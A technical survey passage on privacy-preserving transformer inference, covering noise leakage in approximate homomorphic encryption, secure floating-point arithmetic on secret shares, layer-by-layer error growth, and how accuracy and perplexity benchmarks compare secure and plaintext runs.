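In secure inference, the client usually holds the key and keeps the result. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a hybrid system for long documents, defines security so that the server receives no output, and treats numerical error separately from privacy. This separation holds as long as the client does not share the decrypted numbers. If a hospital reported an odd reading by sending its raw scores to the diagnostics company running the model, the company would have both the ciphertexts and the results.

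The standard remedy is to add fresh random noise to the decrypted result before releasing it, enough to hide the original noise. Limiting an observer's chance of detecting the original noise to at most about 2^−30 requires, by a simple analysis, added noise about 2^30 times as large, which uses 30 bits of precision. Later analyses reduced this to about half as many bits, plus an allowance for the number of results released. Even 15 bits would be too many for a result that has only 14.5 bits of precision after bootstrapping. The designer would need a more precise bootstrapping method or a larger scale, both of which use up modulus.

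The amount of noise to add depends on the size of the original noise, and cryptographers disagree about how to estimate that size. Worst-case bounds are safe but often far above the noise that occurs in practice, so they waste precision. Some libraries instead estimate the noise from trial runs. In 2024, researchers recovered keys from such a library by running computations that produced more noise than the estimate. Developers of the library OpenFHE responded with an application-specific definition of security, in which the parameters are valid only for a declared computation and range of inputs. Critics worry that users will not be able to check these conditions. In a neural network, an activation outside its expected range could make the output inaccurate and weaken the protection of the key.

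Releasing only a rounded answer, such as the predicted class, discards the digits that the attack needs. Exact schemes normally round at decryption, but they are not completely immune, because a decryption error caused by too much noise also reveals information about the key to an observer.

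## Floating-point arithmetic on secret shares

Protocols can avoid fixed-point encoding and truncation errors by having the servers compute on shares of floating-point numbers. This is the most direct way to reproduce the plaintext baseline, but additions, which need no messages in fixed point, then account for most of the communication in a matrix product.

### Sharing the parts of a number

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which holds the significant digits and lies between 1 and 2. For example, 0.1 is 1.6 · 2^−4. Single precision stores the 1.6 as the integer 13,421,773, in units of 2^−23, so the stored value of 0.1 is 1.5 billionths too high. PUMA's fixed-point format stores 0.1 with an error about a thousand times larger.

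The shares of a floating-point number can still be integers. *SECFLOAT* (Rathee, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022), a library for two servers, shares each part of the number separately. The exponent is an element of a 10-bit ring and the mantissa is an element of a 24-bit ring. Two single bits record the sign and whether the number is zero.

Multiplication is fairly simple in this form. The servers add the exponents, multiply the mantissas exactly in 48 bits, round the product to 24 bits and combine the signs. Because they round the exact product, the result is the floating-point number nearest to the true product. Ordinary processors follow the IEEE standard, which requires the same rounding.

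### Adding two shared numbers

Addition is harder because mantissas with different exponents are in different units. The table shows the steps of SecFloat's protocol for 13 + 2.25 in a small format with 4-bit mantissas, where 13 is 13/8 · 2^3 and 2.25 is 9/8 · 2^1.

| Step | On the plain numbers | What the servers need |
|---|---|---|
| Compare | 3 is above 1, so 13 is the larger number | comparisons of exponents and mantissas, then a secret swap |
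| Align | 13 · 2^2 = 52, so both mantissas have exponent 1 | a shared power of two and a multiplication |
| Add | 52 + 9 = 61 | no messages |
| Normalise | shift 61 left by 2 places to 244; the exponent becomes 3 | a search for the highest non-zero bit and a multiplication |
| Round | 244/16 = 15.25, which rounds to 15 | a comparison and a truncation |

The result is 15/8 · 2^3, or 15, the closest number to 15.25 that the format can represent. The integer addition is the only step in which the parties exchange no messages.

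When an ordinary processor adds two single-precision numbers whose exponents differ by more than 24, it can return the larger one immediately, because the smaller is too small to affect the result. The servers cannot stop early, because that would reveal that the exponents are far apart. They instead compute both possible results and select the right one without learning which it is. The shift distance is also secret, so they replace each bit shift with a multiplication by a secret-shared power of two.

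Rounding can overflow the mantissa, so it needs a separate check. With a 4-bit mantissa, for example, 13 + 2.75 = 15.75 rounds up to 16, which does not fit. The protocol detects this with a comparison, sets the mantissa to 8 and raises the exponent to 4.

### SecFloat's accuracy

Rathee and colleagues prove that SecFloat's additions, multiplications and divisions match the IEEE results bit for bit, with two exceptions. SecFloat does not support NaN, the "not a number" result of operations such as 0/0, and returns zero for denormals, numbers too close to zero for the normal format. Intel's math libraries also handle denormals incorrectly in their optimised settings.

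For exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions, the program was run on every possible single-precision input and the results were compared with 500-bit arithmetic. The error was always below 1 ULP. Earlier libraries were much less accurate. For the base-2 logarithm of a number just below 1, the floating-point circuits in ABY, an older two-party framework, gave −0.000000119 instead of −0.000000086.

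Logarithms of numbers near 1 are difficult to compute accurately because of cancellation. The usual method writes 0.999 as 1.998 · 2^−1 and computes log₂ 1.998 − 1, which is 0.99856 − 1. The leading digits cancel, so a rounding error in 0.99856 is much larger relative to the answer, −0.00144. Standard libraries avoid the problem by using double precision, which requires too much communication on shares. When the exponent is −1, SecFloat instead computes log₂(1 − 0.001) directly, which lets it use 28-bit mantissas and cubic polynomials.

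### Communication compared with fixed point

The table lists what one single-precision operation takes in SecFloat, and the time for 100,000 operations on a 3 Gbit/s network.

| Operation | Data sent (KiB) | Rounds | Time for 100,000 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1.11 | 11 | 0.30 |
| Multiplication | 3.13 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Division | 10.27 | 84 | 2.43 |
| Addition | 11.10 | 49 | 3.91 |
| Exponential (2^x) | 37.23 | 187 | 11.28 |
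| Logarithm (base 2) | 51.48 | 256 | 14.94 |

SecFloat's multiplication compares reasonably well with fixed point, where CrypTFlow2's exact truncation alone sends about 1.3 KiB per server. Additions account for most of the gap with fixed point. In a matrix product, SecFloat needs a separate secure addition for every multiplication, and these additions make up 78 per cent of the traffic.

Rathee and colleagues measured the communication and running time of a network that scores how relevant an advertisement is to a user. The network has 874 inputs, three hidden layers and about 343,000 weights. One prediction took 18.3 seconds and used 4.7 GB of communication, close to the 4.65 GiB calculated for one multiplication and one addition per weight. With the same communication per weight, the 85 million weights in BERT's 12 blocks would need about 1.2 terabytes for each token.

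They chose this network because fixed point failed on it. The weights range in magnitude from about 10 down to 10^−7, and the activations vary even more. CrypTFlow, a compiler that tries every scale and keeps the most accurate fixed-point program, found no usable one. Every version either overflowed or rounded small values to zero. A weight of 10^−7 needs at least 23 fractional bits to stay nonzero. The product of two values at that scale has 46 fractional bits, which leaves only 17 integer bits and a sign bit in a 64-bit ring.

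This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a fixed-point format can always be found. It is weaker evidence about transformers, which normalise their vectors in every block. The search also seems to have used one scale for the whole network, so separate scales for each layer might have worked.

Later work reduces the number of separate additions. *Secure Floating-Point Training* (Rathee, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) presents Beacon, a two-party system with special protocols for compound operations such as dot products. The paper proves the precision of these protocols by numerical analysis, and Beacon outperforms earlier floating-point libraries by more than six times. One way to combine additions is to align all the terms to the largest exponent, add them as integers, and normalise and round once. *Secure addition of floating points* reports gains of up to 13 times from combining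 1,024 additions. Even a sixfold reduction in traffic would leave BERT at about 200 gigabytes per token.

### Sharing ordinary floating-point numbers

*Secure multiparty computations in floating-point arithmetic* (Guo, Hannun and colleagues, 2020) uses shares that are ordinary double-precision numbers. To share x, its owner draws a random y between −γ and γ, then gives x − y to one server and y to the other. The servers then compute with the processor's normal floating-point instructions.

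This hides x less well than a ring does, because real numbers do not wrap around. Suppose x is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and γ is 100,000. A server that receives a share of 100,000.5 can infer that x is 1, because if x were −1, the share could not exceed 99,999. Shares that reveal x occur once in 100,000 cases. In general, a share leaks at most β/γ bits about a number whose magnitude is at most β, and this example reaches that bound exactly.

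A larger γ reduces the leak but increases the rounding error. Squaring x with a prepared triple involves terms of about γ², which cancel. With γ = 100,000, these terms are around 10 billion, where neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 0.000002 apart. For x between −1 and 1, the bound on the rounding error is 6γ²ε, where ε is the machine precision of 2.2 · 10^−16, and the bound on the leak is 6/γ bits. The two bounds are numerically equal when γ is the cube root of 1/ε, about 165,000. Guo and colleagues use 100,000, which limits the error to about 0.000013 and the leak to 0.00006 bits per squaring.

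They summarise the leak as at most a millionth of a bit per number, or one bit for a megapixel image. But under their theorems, with γ = 100,000, sharing a number of size 1 can leak 10 millionths of a bit, so a megapixel image could leak up to 10 bits before any computation starts.

The experiments trained the same regression models on secret shares and in plaintext. On handwritten digits, both reached a test accuracy of 0.917. On a task with seven types of forest, accuracy on shares was 0.710, within 0.001 of plaintext. The results also agreed on a classic data set of Prussian soldiers killed by horse kicks, where private training took about 100 times as long as plaintext.

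All of these models have a single layer of weights. In a transformer, the leaks would add up. The bound on the leak from one exponential, computed with the 20 squarings used in the experiments, is 120β/γ, or 0.012 bits for a score between −10 and 0. BERT computes about 2.4 million attention exponentials for a 128-token text, so the bounds total about 28,000 bits. The text holds at most about 1,900 bits, since each token is one of roughly 30,000. The real leak is probably much smaller, but the bound would no longer guarantee any privacy.

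### Transformers and low-precision formats

Current transformer systems still mostly use fixed point. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes fast systems as collections of fixed-point operators, each with its own protocol, and identifies correctness under wrap-around as a recurring difficulty. Designers who need more accuracy often add fractional bits instead of changing the format. *SecDVA* (2026), a system for estimating the value of training data, temporarily doubles its precision, for example to 24 bits, while computing an inverse. Its softmax sends 1.95 times as much data as that of Shark (2025), a secure inference system, and its GELU sends 5.3 times as much, though part of the increase comes from keeping intermediate results for computing derivatives.

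*Secure Computation for Fixed-point and Floating-point Arithmetic* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents three-server protocols for floating-point addition and multiplication that use a constant number of rounds and about 95 per cent less communication than earlier protocols. Addition is more than three times as fast as in SecFloat and multiplication more than five times as fast, probably in part because of the third server. The paper also makes fixed-point multiplication more than three times as fast, so fixed point keeps much of its speed advantage.

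Shorter mantissas could narrow the gap. Many language models run in bfloat16, which has the same exponent range as single precision but only an 8-bit mantissa. SecFloat's correctness proofs for addition, multiplication and division cover this format. By Rathee and colleagues' formula, with a 128-bit security parameter, multiplying two 8-bit mantissas takes about 4,500 bits of communication, compared with 14,800 for 24-bit ones. However, SecFloat's math functions support only single precision, and Rathee and colleagues did not test a transformer.

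Floating point would suit the values in language models. Dettmers and colleagues observed in 2022 that most weights and activations lie in a narrow range and only a few are very large. Because of these outliers, a fixed-point format must reserve integer bits that most values don't need. In *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, Zhao and Fang (2026) use this pattern to address the delay from non-linear functions without retraining the model.

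### The order of operations

A protocol may perform every operation correctly and still not match the plaintext baseline bit for bit, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order in which its terms are added. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing. Adding the two ones together first and then adding 16,777,216 gives 16,777,218. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the same matrix-vector product often differs between graphics cards because they add in different orders.

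A secure floating-point run must therefore copy the order of additions used by one particular program on one kind of hardware, and that order may require many rounds of communication between the servers. Adding 768 products one after another takes 767 additions of 49 rounds each, or about 37,600 rounds. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums, and so on takes 10 levels and 490 rounds, but can change the last bits of the result.

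Combined sums also differ from the baseline because they round once instead of 767 times. *Secure and Accurate Summation of Many Floating-Point Numbers* (2023) describes a secure version of a superaccumulator, which stores a running total in enough bits to keep the low digits. Its sum is usually closer to the exact value than the baseline's, so the two often differ in their last bits.

SecFloat and Intel's library can also return different numbers for the same exponential, because an error below 1 ULP allows a library to return the representable number just above or just below the exact result. To match Intel's library on every input, a protocol would have to reproduce its rounding choices, and SecFloat avoids the high-degree polynomials and wide formats that Intel's library uses because they require so much communication on shares.

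## How errors grow from layer to layer

An error in a transformer's first block can reach the output because each part adds its result to the residual stream, which keeps any error already there. Later parts also compute on the wrong numbers and produce further errors. The final error depends on how much error each part adds and how strongly it magnifies the error it receives.

### A recurrence for residual networks

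The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 blocks and therefore 24 parts, counting attention and feed-forward separately. Each part reads a vector x from the residual stream, computes F(x) and passes on x + F(x). Suppose that no entry of x is off by more than e. The addition carries this error forward unchanged. F also gives a different output, because its input is different. If part l magnifies an input error by at most Kₗ, this second effect is at most Kₗ·e. Rounding and approximation inside the part add a new error of at most dₗ. Together these give

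eₗ ≤ (1 + Kₗ)·eₗ₋₁ + dₗ

Each new error is multiplied by 1 + K once for each later part. If K and d are the same for every part, the bound after 24 parts is d·((1 + K)^24 − 1)/K, or 24d when K is zero.

Let d be 2^−18, one unit in PUMA's fixed-point format. The final error is then at most 0.00009 with K = 0, 0.13 with K = 0.5, and 64 with K = 1. At K = 1, the first part's error alone accounts for 32 of the 64, because each of the 23 later parts doubles it. To keep the bound from growing, the format would need one more fractional bit for each additional part. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 96 parts, so a 64-bit ring would run out of bits long before the bound became useful.

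Real worst-case values of K are far above 1. A row of 768 weights of size 0.1 can turn input errors of one unit into an output error of 76.8 units if the errors have the same signs as the weights. Even K = 10 gives a bound of about 4·10^18 after 24 parts, which is too large to rule out any change in the output, however accurate the actual run was.

### Errors that partly cancel

Errors with random signs rarely all push the result in the same direction. If 24 independent errors average zero and each has a typical (root-mean-square) size of d, their sum has a typical size of √24·d, or about 4.9d, instead of 24d. In the row of 768 weights, independent errors of one unit typically add up to 2.8 units instead of 76.8.

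The recurrence has a statistical version. If the error that F produces is unrelated in direction to the error already in the stream, their squares add, so eₗ² is about (1 + K²)·eₗ₋₁² + d². Here K is the typical magnification and d the typical new error. For 24 parts and d = 2^−18, the two versions give these results:

| K | Worst case | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00009 | 0.00002 |
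| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 64 | 0.016 |

The statistical estimate is reliable only if errors average zero, are independent of each other, and include no rare, very large errors such as wrap errors. Probabilistic truncation meets the independence assumption fairly well, because every truncation uses a fresh random mask. But an encoded weight has the same rounding error for every token and in every run. PUMA's exponential is too low for every negative input, so its errors share a sign and can't be expected to cancel.

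### Rounding bias

Ordinary truncation also produces errors that share a sign, making results half a unit too low on average. If 24 parts each truncate their output once, the residual stream ends up about 12 units too low, even if no part magnifies the error. Unbiased random rounding has a typical error of 0.4 units per truncation, which adds up to about 2 units over 24 parts. The difference grows with the number of truncations, and after 10,000 the bias is 5,000 units, while the random error is typically about 41.

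Layer normalisation removes some of this bias as a side effect, because subtracting the mean of the vector also removes any shift that is the same in every entry. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm instead, which divides each vector by its root mean square without subtracting the mean, so the shift stays.

Probabilistic truncation can be biased. SecureML's two-server method is unbiased, but the three-server method that reveals x − r is biased if the servers round both x − r and r down. In the earlier example of 75 divided by 16, they get 4 in twelve cases out of sixteen and 3 in the other four. The average is 3.75, which is almost a whole unit too low and twice the average bias of ordinary truncation. Rounding the revealed number up removes the bias without any extra messages. For exact truncation, adding half a unit before the shift has a similar effect, and it also needs no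 extra messages because the servers are adding a public constant to shares.

### How sensitive each part is

Estimating K for a real transformer requires an analysis of each part. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) provides one for floating-point inference. It uses condition numbers, which measure how strongly a function magnifies a small change in its input. Squaring, for example, has a relative condition number of 2, so an input that is 1 per cent too large gives an output about 2 per cent too large. An absolute condition number compares absolute changes and plays the role of K in the recurrence.

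Normalisation can amplify errors when a vector has one very large entry, as is typical in modern language models. Suppose that a vector has 768 entries, all equal except for one that is about 28 times as large. If every entry changes by at most 1 per cent of its own value, no output of RMSNorm changes by more than about 2 per cent, but a small output of layer normalisation can change by about 57 per cent. This happens because layer normalisation subtracts the mean, which is close to the small entries and so cancels most of their value.

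The comparison reverses if the test allows every entry to change by 1 per cent of the largest entry and measures output error relative to the largest output entry. RMSNorm can then magnify the error about 14 times, and layer normalisation only about twice. Measured this way, the condition number of RMSNorm is at most (√n + 1)/2 for a vector of n entries when the learned scale factors are equal. However, the rounding error that RMSNorm itself adds is always small relative to its output, whereas the error added by layer normalisation depends on the background entries.

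The feed-forward part is simpler. The slope of GELU is never more than 8/7, so the function itself hardly magnifies errors. Any larger magnification comes from the two weight matrices around it.

Small relative errors in the scores passed to softmax can change the weights a lot when the scores are large. For example, two tokens that both score 100 should each get half of the weight. If one score is 1 per cent too high and the other 1 per cent too low, the scores become 101 and 99, and the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. Small absolute errors have little effect: if no score is off by more than 0.01, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most 0.01, whatever the number of tokens.

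The last property explains a result about attention, which is that its sensitivity does not have to grow with the length of the text. For one attention head, the bound has the form

‖V‖·(1 + 2·‖Q‖·‖K‖·X²/√h)

where ‖Q‖, ‖K‖ and ‖V‖ measure the sizes of the matrices that produce Q, K and V, X is the size of the largest token vector, and h is the length of the head's query and key vectors. The 1 stands for errors in the rows of V. Attention takes a weighted average of these rows with weights that add up to one, so averaging over more tokens cannot make the error larger than the largest error in any row. The second term stands for errors in the scores, which pass through softmax. An earlier bound that was also independent of length grew exponentially with X², whereas this one grows only in proportion to X².

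Attention also adds rounding errors of its own, and longer sums involve more roundings. But trained models usually give nearly all the weight to a few tokens, and in floating point the tiny exponentials of the others do not change the running sum. For a context of a million tokens in which about 100 matter, Budzinskiy and colleagues estimate a relative error of about 140 single-precision rounding errors instead of a million.

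### Weight size and the growing residual stream

Combining the parts gives the same recurrence as above, except that K changes with depth. Each part first normalises its input, dividing it by the size of the residual stream. If the stream has grown tenfold, an error of the same absolute size is only a tenth as large when it reaches the part's weights. The magnification is therefore roughly proportional to the size of the weights divided by the size of the stream.

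The stream usually grows with depth, because each part adds to it. The table applies this to the earlier example of 24 parts with d = 2^−18, starting from K = 1 in the first part.

| Growth of the residual stream | K in part l | Bound after 24 parts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 64 |
| with the square root of depth | 1/√l | 0.006 |
| in proportion to depth | 1/l | 0.0003 |

Early in training, the size of the stream typically grows with the square root of the number of parts, because the outputs of different parts point in unrelated directions. It grows in proportion to the number of parts when all the outputs point the same way. With square-root growth, scaling the weights that write into the stream by one over the square root of the number of parts keeps the bound under control at any depth. GPT-2 introduced this scaling for initialisation, and it has since become standard.

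Making these output weights smaller does not necessarily make inference more accurate, though. Halving all of them halves the absolute error, but it also roughly halves the stream, so the relative error stays about the same. Budzinskiy and colleagues conclude that rescaling can affect the relative error only if it changes how the stream grows.

They tested this on a trained GPT-2 XL and a copy with random weights, comparing the usual single-precision run with a double-precision run on 100 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. The weight sizes in the bound were 30 to 100 times larger in the trained model, but they were so large in both models that the researchers called the bound "practically vacuous".

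The measured errors grew much more slowly. In the random model, they grew slower than exponentially, as the theory predicts, and slower than the bound. In the trained model, the error grew exponentially with depth, but slowly, which corresponds to a small and fairly constant K. A K of 0.05, for example, would magnify an error from the first part about 100 times over the 95 parts that follow. The theory had predicted polynomial growth for the trained model. Budzinskiy and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to weights that vary in size from block to block, which their theorem does not allow for.

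Rescaling the output weights of the random model changed the absolute error in proportion. The same was true of the trained model, except between scale factors of 2 and 5. Somewhere in that range, the residual stream switched to a different pattern of growth. The relative error followed the same course at every scale except where the pattern of growth changed. This supports the theory's main qualitative claim, although the theory's numerical bound is useless.

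### From floating point to fixed point

These results need care when applied to secure inference, because fixed-point rounding errors do not scale with the number being rounded. Some of the theory becomes more favourable and some no longer holds.

Residual additions are more accurate in fixed point, which avoids the rounding error that each floating-point addition makes and that grows with the size of the values in the residual stream. Softmax also benefits, because its input scores are encoded more accurately. In bfloat16, a score of 100 can be off by 0.25, and two equal scores with errors of that size in opposite directions would get weights of 0.62 and 0.38. In PUMA's format, the encoding error is at most 0.000002 for a score of any size, though earlier errors in Q and K can make the score much less accurate than that, because the matrix product multiplies them by large entries. Subtracting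 the largest score before the exponential can quadruple the sensitivity bound in the floating-point analysis, but on shares the subtraction is exact and does not make softmax more sensitive.

In fixed-point arithmetic, unlike floating point, the relative error depends on the scale of the residual stream. Halving the weights that write to the residual stream halves the stream but not the fixed-point errors, so the relative error doubles. Normalisation then divides the error by the root mean square of the vector, so an error of one unit becomes about ten units if the root mean square is 0.1. Two models that are equally accurate in floating point and differ only in the scale of the residual stream can therefore need different numbers of fractional bits.

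Very large activations can increase the relative rounding error in the other entries, because normalisation makes those entries much smaller. Suppose that one of 768 entries is 2,000 and the others are about 0.2. The root mean square is 72, so normalisation turns 0.2 into 0.0028. Rounding can change this number by 0.07 per cent with 18 fractional bits, and by 4 per cent with 12 bits, which several two-party systems use.

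Computing the root mean square also requires squaring the entries, and in PUMA's format the square of an activation above about 11,600 would overflow before truncation. Budzinskiy and colleagues leave overflow out of their analysis. That is reasonable for floating-point formats with a wide range, but a fixed-point ring requires a separate overflow check for every layer.

Softmax weights are often too small for fixed point. Suppose that in a context of a million tokens, one token has the top score and all the others score 13 lower. After the top score is subtracted, each of the others has an exponential of 0.0000023, which is 0.6 units at 18 fractional bits. Together these exponentials add up to 2.26, so the top token should get 31 per cent of the weight. If the protocol rounds down, they all become zero and the top token gets 100 per cent. Unbiased rounding turns about six in ten of them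 into one unit and the rest into zero, so the sum is almost exactly right. The weights after the division are smaller still, about 0.2 units each, and also need unbiased rounding. With 128 tokens, the error from rounding down would be negligible, because the lost exponentials would add up to only 0.0003.

### Growth in simulated encrypted runs

Few studies measure the error at each layer of a secure transformer. Perplexity gaps between secure and floating-point GPT-2 models of increasing depth give indirect evidence of how the error grows, since perplexity is computed only from the final outputs.

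*Layer-Parallel Inference Reduces Encrypted Nonlinear Depth in Transformers* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a method for shortening the chain of layers that must run in sequence. Ordinary inference computes each layer from the output of the previous one. This method runs the first layers that way but starts the remaining ones from guesses at their inputs, so they can all run at once. A correction step then combines their outputs and updates the guesses. After a few rounds, the result is close to that of ordinary inference.

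In the simplest version, the correction only adds up the changes from layer to layer. This treats K in the recurrence as zero, so a change in one layer's output passes through the later layers at its original size. The correction needs no ciphertext multiplications. If a model has 24 layers and the last 18 run in parallel for four rounds, a value passes through 6 + 4 = 10 layers in sequence instead of 24.

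Han and colleagues simulated encryption by replacing the non-linear functions with polynomials, and compared sequential and parallel computation on eight models from four architecture families. On a model with 500 million parameters that had been trained for the parallel method, parallel computation reduced the estimated number of bootstrapping operations from 53 to 20. The approximations multiplied that model's perplexity by 1.42 in the sequential run and by 1.36 in the parallel run. This ratio, called "error amplification", was also lower for the parallel run on all the other models.

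The parallel method's advantage in accuracy is smaller than these two figures suggest, because the perplexities of the two encrypted runs were within 1.2 per cent of each other. If amplification means the ratio of encrypted to unencrypted perplexity for the same method, as the 42 per cent suggests, the parallel method must have started with an unencrypted perplexity 3 to 6 per cent higher than the sequential one, which offset its smaller relative loss. Its main benefit is the saving in bootstrapping.

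In this study, the degree-12 polynomial for softmax caused most of the error, while the arithmetic noise of CKKS was negligible. A 42 per cent rise in perplexity is large, so these results describe rather coarse approximations. With more accurate approximations, the new errors d would be much smaller, and the difference between the two orders of computation could be larger or smaller.

New errors also vary between layers. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a softmax that divides the scores by a power of two to fit them within a polynomial's range, then restores the original scale by repeatedly squaring and renormalising the weights. Each round doubles the relative differences between the errors in the weights. For 128 tokens, scores that span a range of 64 need four rounds, which multiply these differences by 16, while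 a range of 128 needs five rounds, which multiply them by 32.

The developers found wider distributions in some places, such as the last layer, layer 31. There they chose the shift separately for each attention head and used the largest number of rounds that any head needed. For other intermediate values, they measured the range in every layer and round, added a safety factor and fitted a separate polynomial. A single K and d for the whole network would hide this variation, and the measured ranges apply only to text similar to that used to measure them.

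### Generated text and cached values

A model that writes text stores the rows of K and V for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so it computes only the rows for each new token. *CryptoGen* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-party system that keeps this cache encrypted and reuses it. For inputs of 128 to 512 tokens, earlier systems, which reprocess the whole text at each step, take 4.4 to 7.6 times as long per token.

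A longer text does not by itself add steps to the recurrence. An error in a cached row enters the computation for a new token at the block where it arose and can then move only to later blocks, so in a 12-block model it passes through at most 24 parts. The weighted average in attention also keeps the errors of many cached rows from adding up.

With caching, however, a row has the same error every time the model uses it. A system that recomputes the rows draws new random roundings for each token, so its errors differ from step to step and partly average out. A wrap error in the cache would affect all the text that follows, whereas recomputation would almost certainly remove it at the next step. CryptoGen refreshes its cached ciphertexts with a protocol that combines homomorphic encryption and computation on shares, but this only restores room for further operations and cannot correct a number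 that was already wrong. Budzinskiy and colleagues exclude caching from their analysis, so their bounds do not cover these repeated errors.

An error at the end of the network can return to its beginning only through the chosen token. If the servers choose the token exactly, for example on secret shares, and look up its exact embedding, the next step starts from the same embedding as the plaintext baseline whenever both runs pick the same token. The error in the scores then has no further effect. Once the secure run picks a different token, the two texts can diverge completely. If the runs picked different tokens at one position in 1,000, about 39 per cent of texts with 500 tokens would differ from the baseline somewhere. How often the picks differ depends on how close the top two scores are. If the model draws tokens at random, both runs must also use the same random numbers for the comparison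 to be meaningful.

Encrypted token selection under CKKS can produce a blend of embeddings, a case Rho and colleagues studied, rather than the embedding of a single token. The blend carries a partial error into the next step, where it can grow.

Choosing discrete tokens can in principle keep small numerical errors from changing a text of almost any length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) constructs transformers that simulate a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer, by writing out its steps as tokens. The numbers in the residual stream are only −1, 0 and 1 before rounding, and the attention scores are far enough apart that small errors cannot change which token ranks highest. By the paper's analysis, rounding activations and attention weights to bfloat16 leaves the generated tokens correct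 for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. In earlier constructions, which store positions in ever finer digits, rounding can cause failures at short lengths even at 32-bit precision.

This shows that long outputs do not necessarily require high precision, but the researchers designed these networks by hand, and training does not produce such clean gaps by default. In their experiments with small trained models that solve Sudokus step by step, longer texts did cause failures. Using a larger model helped, while moving from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference, so rounding was probably not the cause.

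Direct tests of secure generation are scarce because it is so slow. Yubeaton, Mo and colleagues (2024) note in *TruncFormer* that PUMA takes more than 200 seconds to produce one token from an eight-token input on Llama-7B, so a 500-token answer would take more than a day. They therefore emulated the fixed-point arithmetic on unencrypted data, truncating only where a number might otherwise overflow. They found that the iterations for functions such as the inverse square root often failed to converge from CrypTen's starting guesses, so they lowered some guesses and added iterations.

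TruncFormer includes a test on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that each require a working Python function. The original Llama-7B solved 2 problems, compared with 4 for TruncFormer's version and 3 for an emulated version of PUMA. The original Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 19, and both fixed-point versions solved 17. A program fails if a single important token is wrong, so the test would have exposed errors that build up badly over a long answer. Differences of one or two problems are too small to show whether fixed-point arithmetic helps or harms. The scores also do not measure how many programs differed from the original model's, because two different programs can both pass or both fail.

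## Accuracy, Matthews correlation and perplexity

Most designers of secure transformers test the whole network by running a public benchmark both in floating point and securely, then comparing the scores, usually accuracy, Matthews correlation or perplexity. Each metric reduces thousands of outputs to one number and obscures different errors.

### The three scores

Accuracy is the share of test items that the network answers correctly. It works well when the classes are about equally common, as in QNLI, where the network decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Guessing on QNLI scores about 50 per cent. QNLI is part of GLUE, a collection of English-language tests that most papers in this field use.

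CoLA, another GLUE task, asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Its validation set has 721 acceptable and 322 unacceptable sentences, so a network that accepted every sentence would reach 69 per cent accuracy. CoLA therefore uses Matthews correlation, which is calculated from all four cells of the confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted classes.

| | Network accepts | Network rejects |
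|---|---|---|
| 721 acceptable sentences | 680 | 41 |
| 322 unacceptable sentences | 122 | 200 |

Write TP for the 680 sentences that the network rightly accepts, TN for the 200 it rightly rejects, FP for the 122 it wrongly accepts and FN for the 41 it wrongly rejects. The Matthews correlation is

(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The numerator of the Matthews correlation is 680·200 − 122·41 = 130,998 and the denominator is about 211,832, which gives 0.618. Accuracy is 880 out of 1,043, or 84.4 per cent. A correlation of 1 means every answer is right, −1 means every answer is wrong, and 0 means the answers have no relation to the true classes. For a network that accepts everything, TN and FN are zero, so the score is 0 by convention.

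In this example, one more wrong answer lowers accuracy by 0.001 and the Matthews correlation by about 0.0025, a drop about two and a half times as large.

Perplexity applies to models that predict the next token. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each actual next token. If a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02, the negative log probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91, their average is 2.07, and the perplexity is 7.95. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

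The difference between two perplexities is easier to interpret as the natural logarithm of their ratio, which is the average difference in log-loss per token, in nats. If the secure model's loss is 0.01 nats higher, the probability it gives the correct token is about 1 per cent lower on (geometric) average.

### PUMA on three classification tasks and three sizes of GPT-2

Dong and colleagues loaded published models into PUMA without retraining them and compared the results with those of the floating-point code. They tested three BERT-family models on CoLA, QNLI and RTE, a task of predicting whether one text implies another. The table gives the floating-point score first and PUMA's second.

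| Model | CoLA (Matthews correlation) | RTE (accuracy) | QNLI (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.616 / 0.613 | 0.700 / 0.700 | 0.916 / 0.916 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.629 / 0.618 | 0.805 / 0.805 | 0.920 / 0.918 |
| BERT-large | 0.686 / 0.690 | 0.755 / 0.747 | 0.922 / 0.918 |

The largest gap, 0.011, is for RoBERTa on CoLA. If the test used the standard 1,043 sentences, this gap is a net loss of only four or five correct answers. BERT-large scored higher on CoLA under PUMA than in floating point, a net gain of about two correct answers. Its lower accuracy on RTE is consistent with getting 207 answers right instead of 209, out of the 277 in the usual validation set.

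For three sizes of GPT-2, Dong and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Floating point | PUMA | Gap in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 16.284 | 16.284 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 12.536 | 12.540 | 0.0003 |
| GPT-2 Large | 10.142 | 10.161 | 0.0019 |

Even the largest gap is tiny, corresponding to a probability of 0.0998 for the right token instead of 0.1. The gap grows with model size, as expected if errors build up over more layers, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

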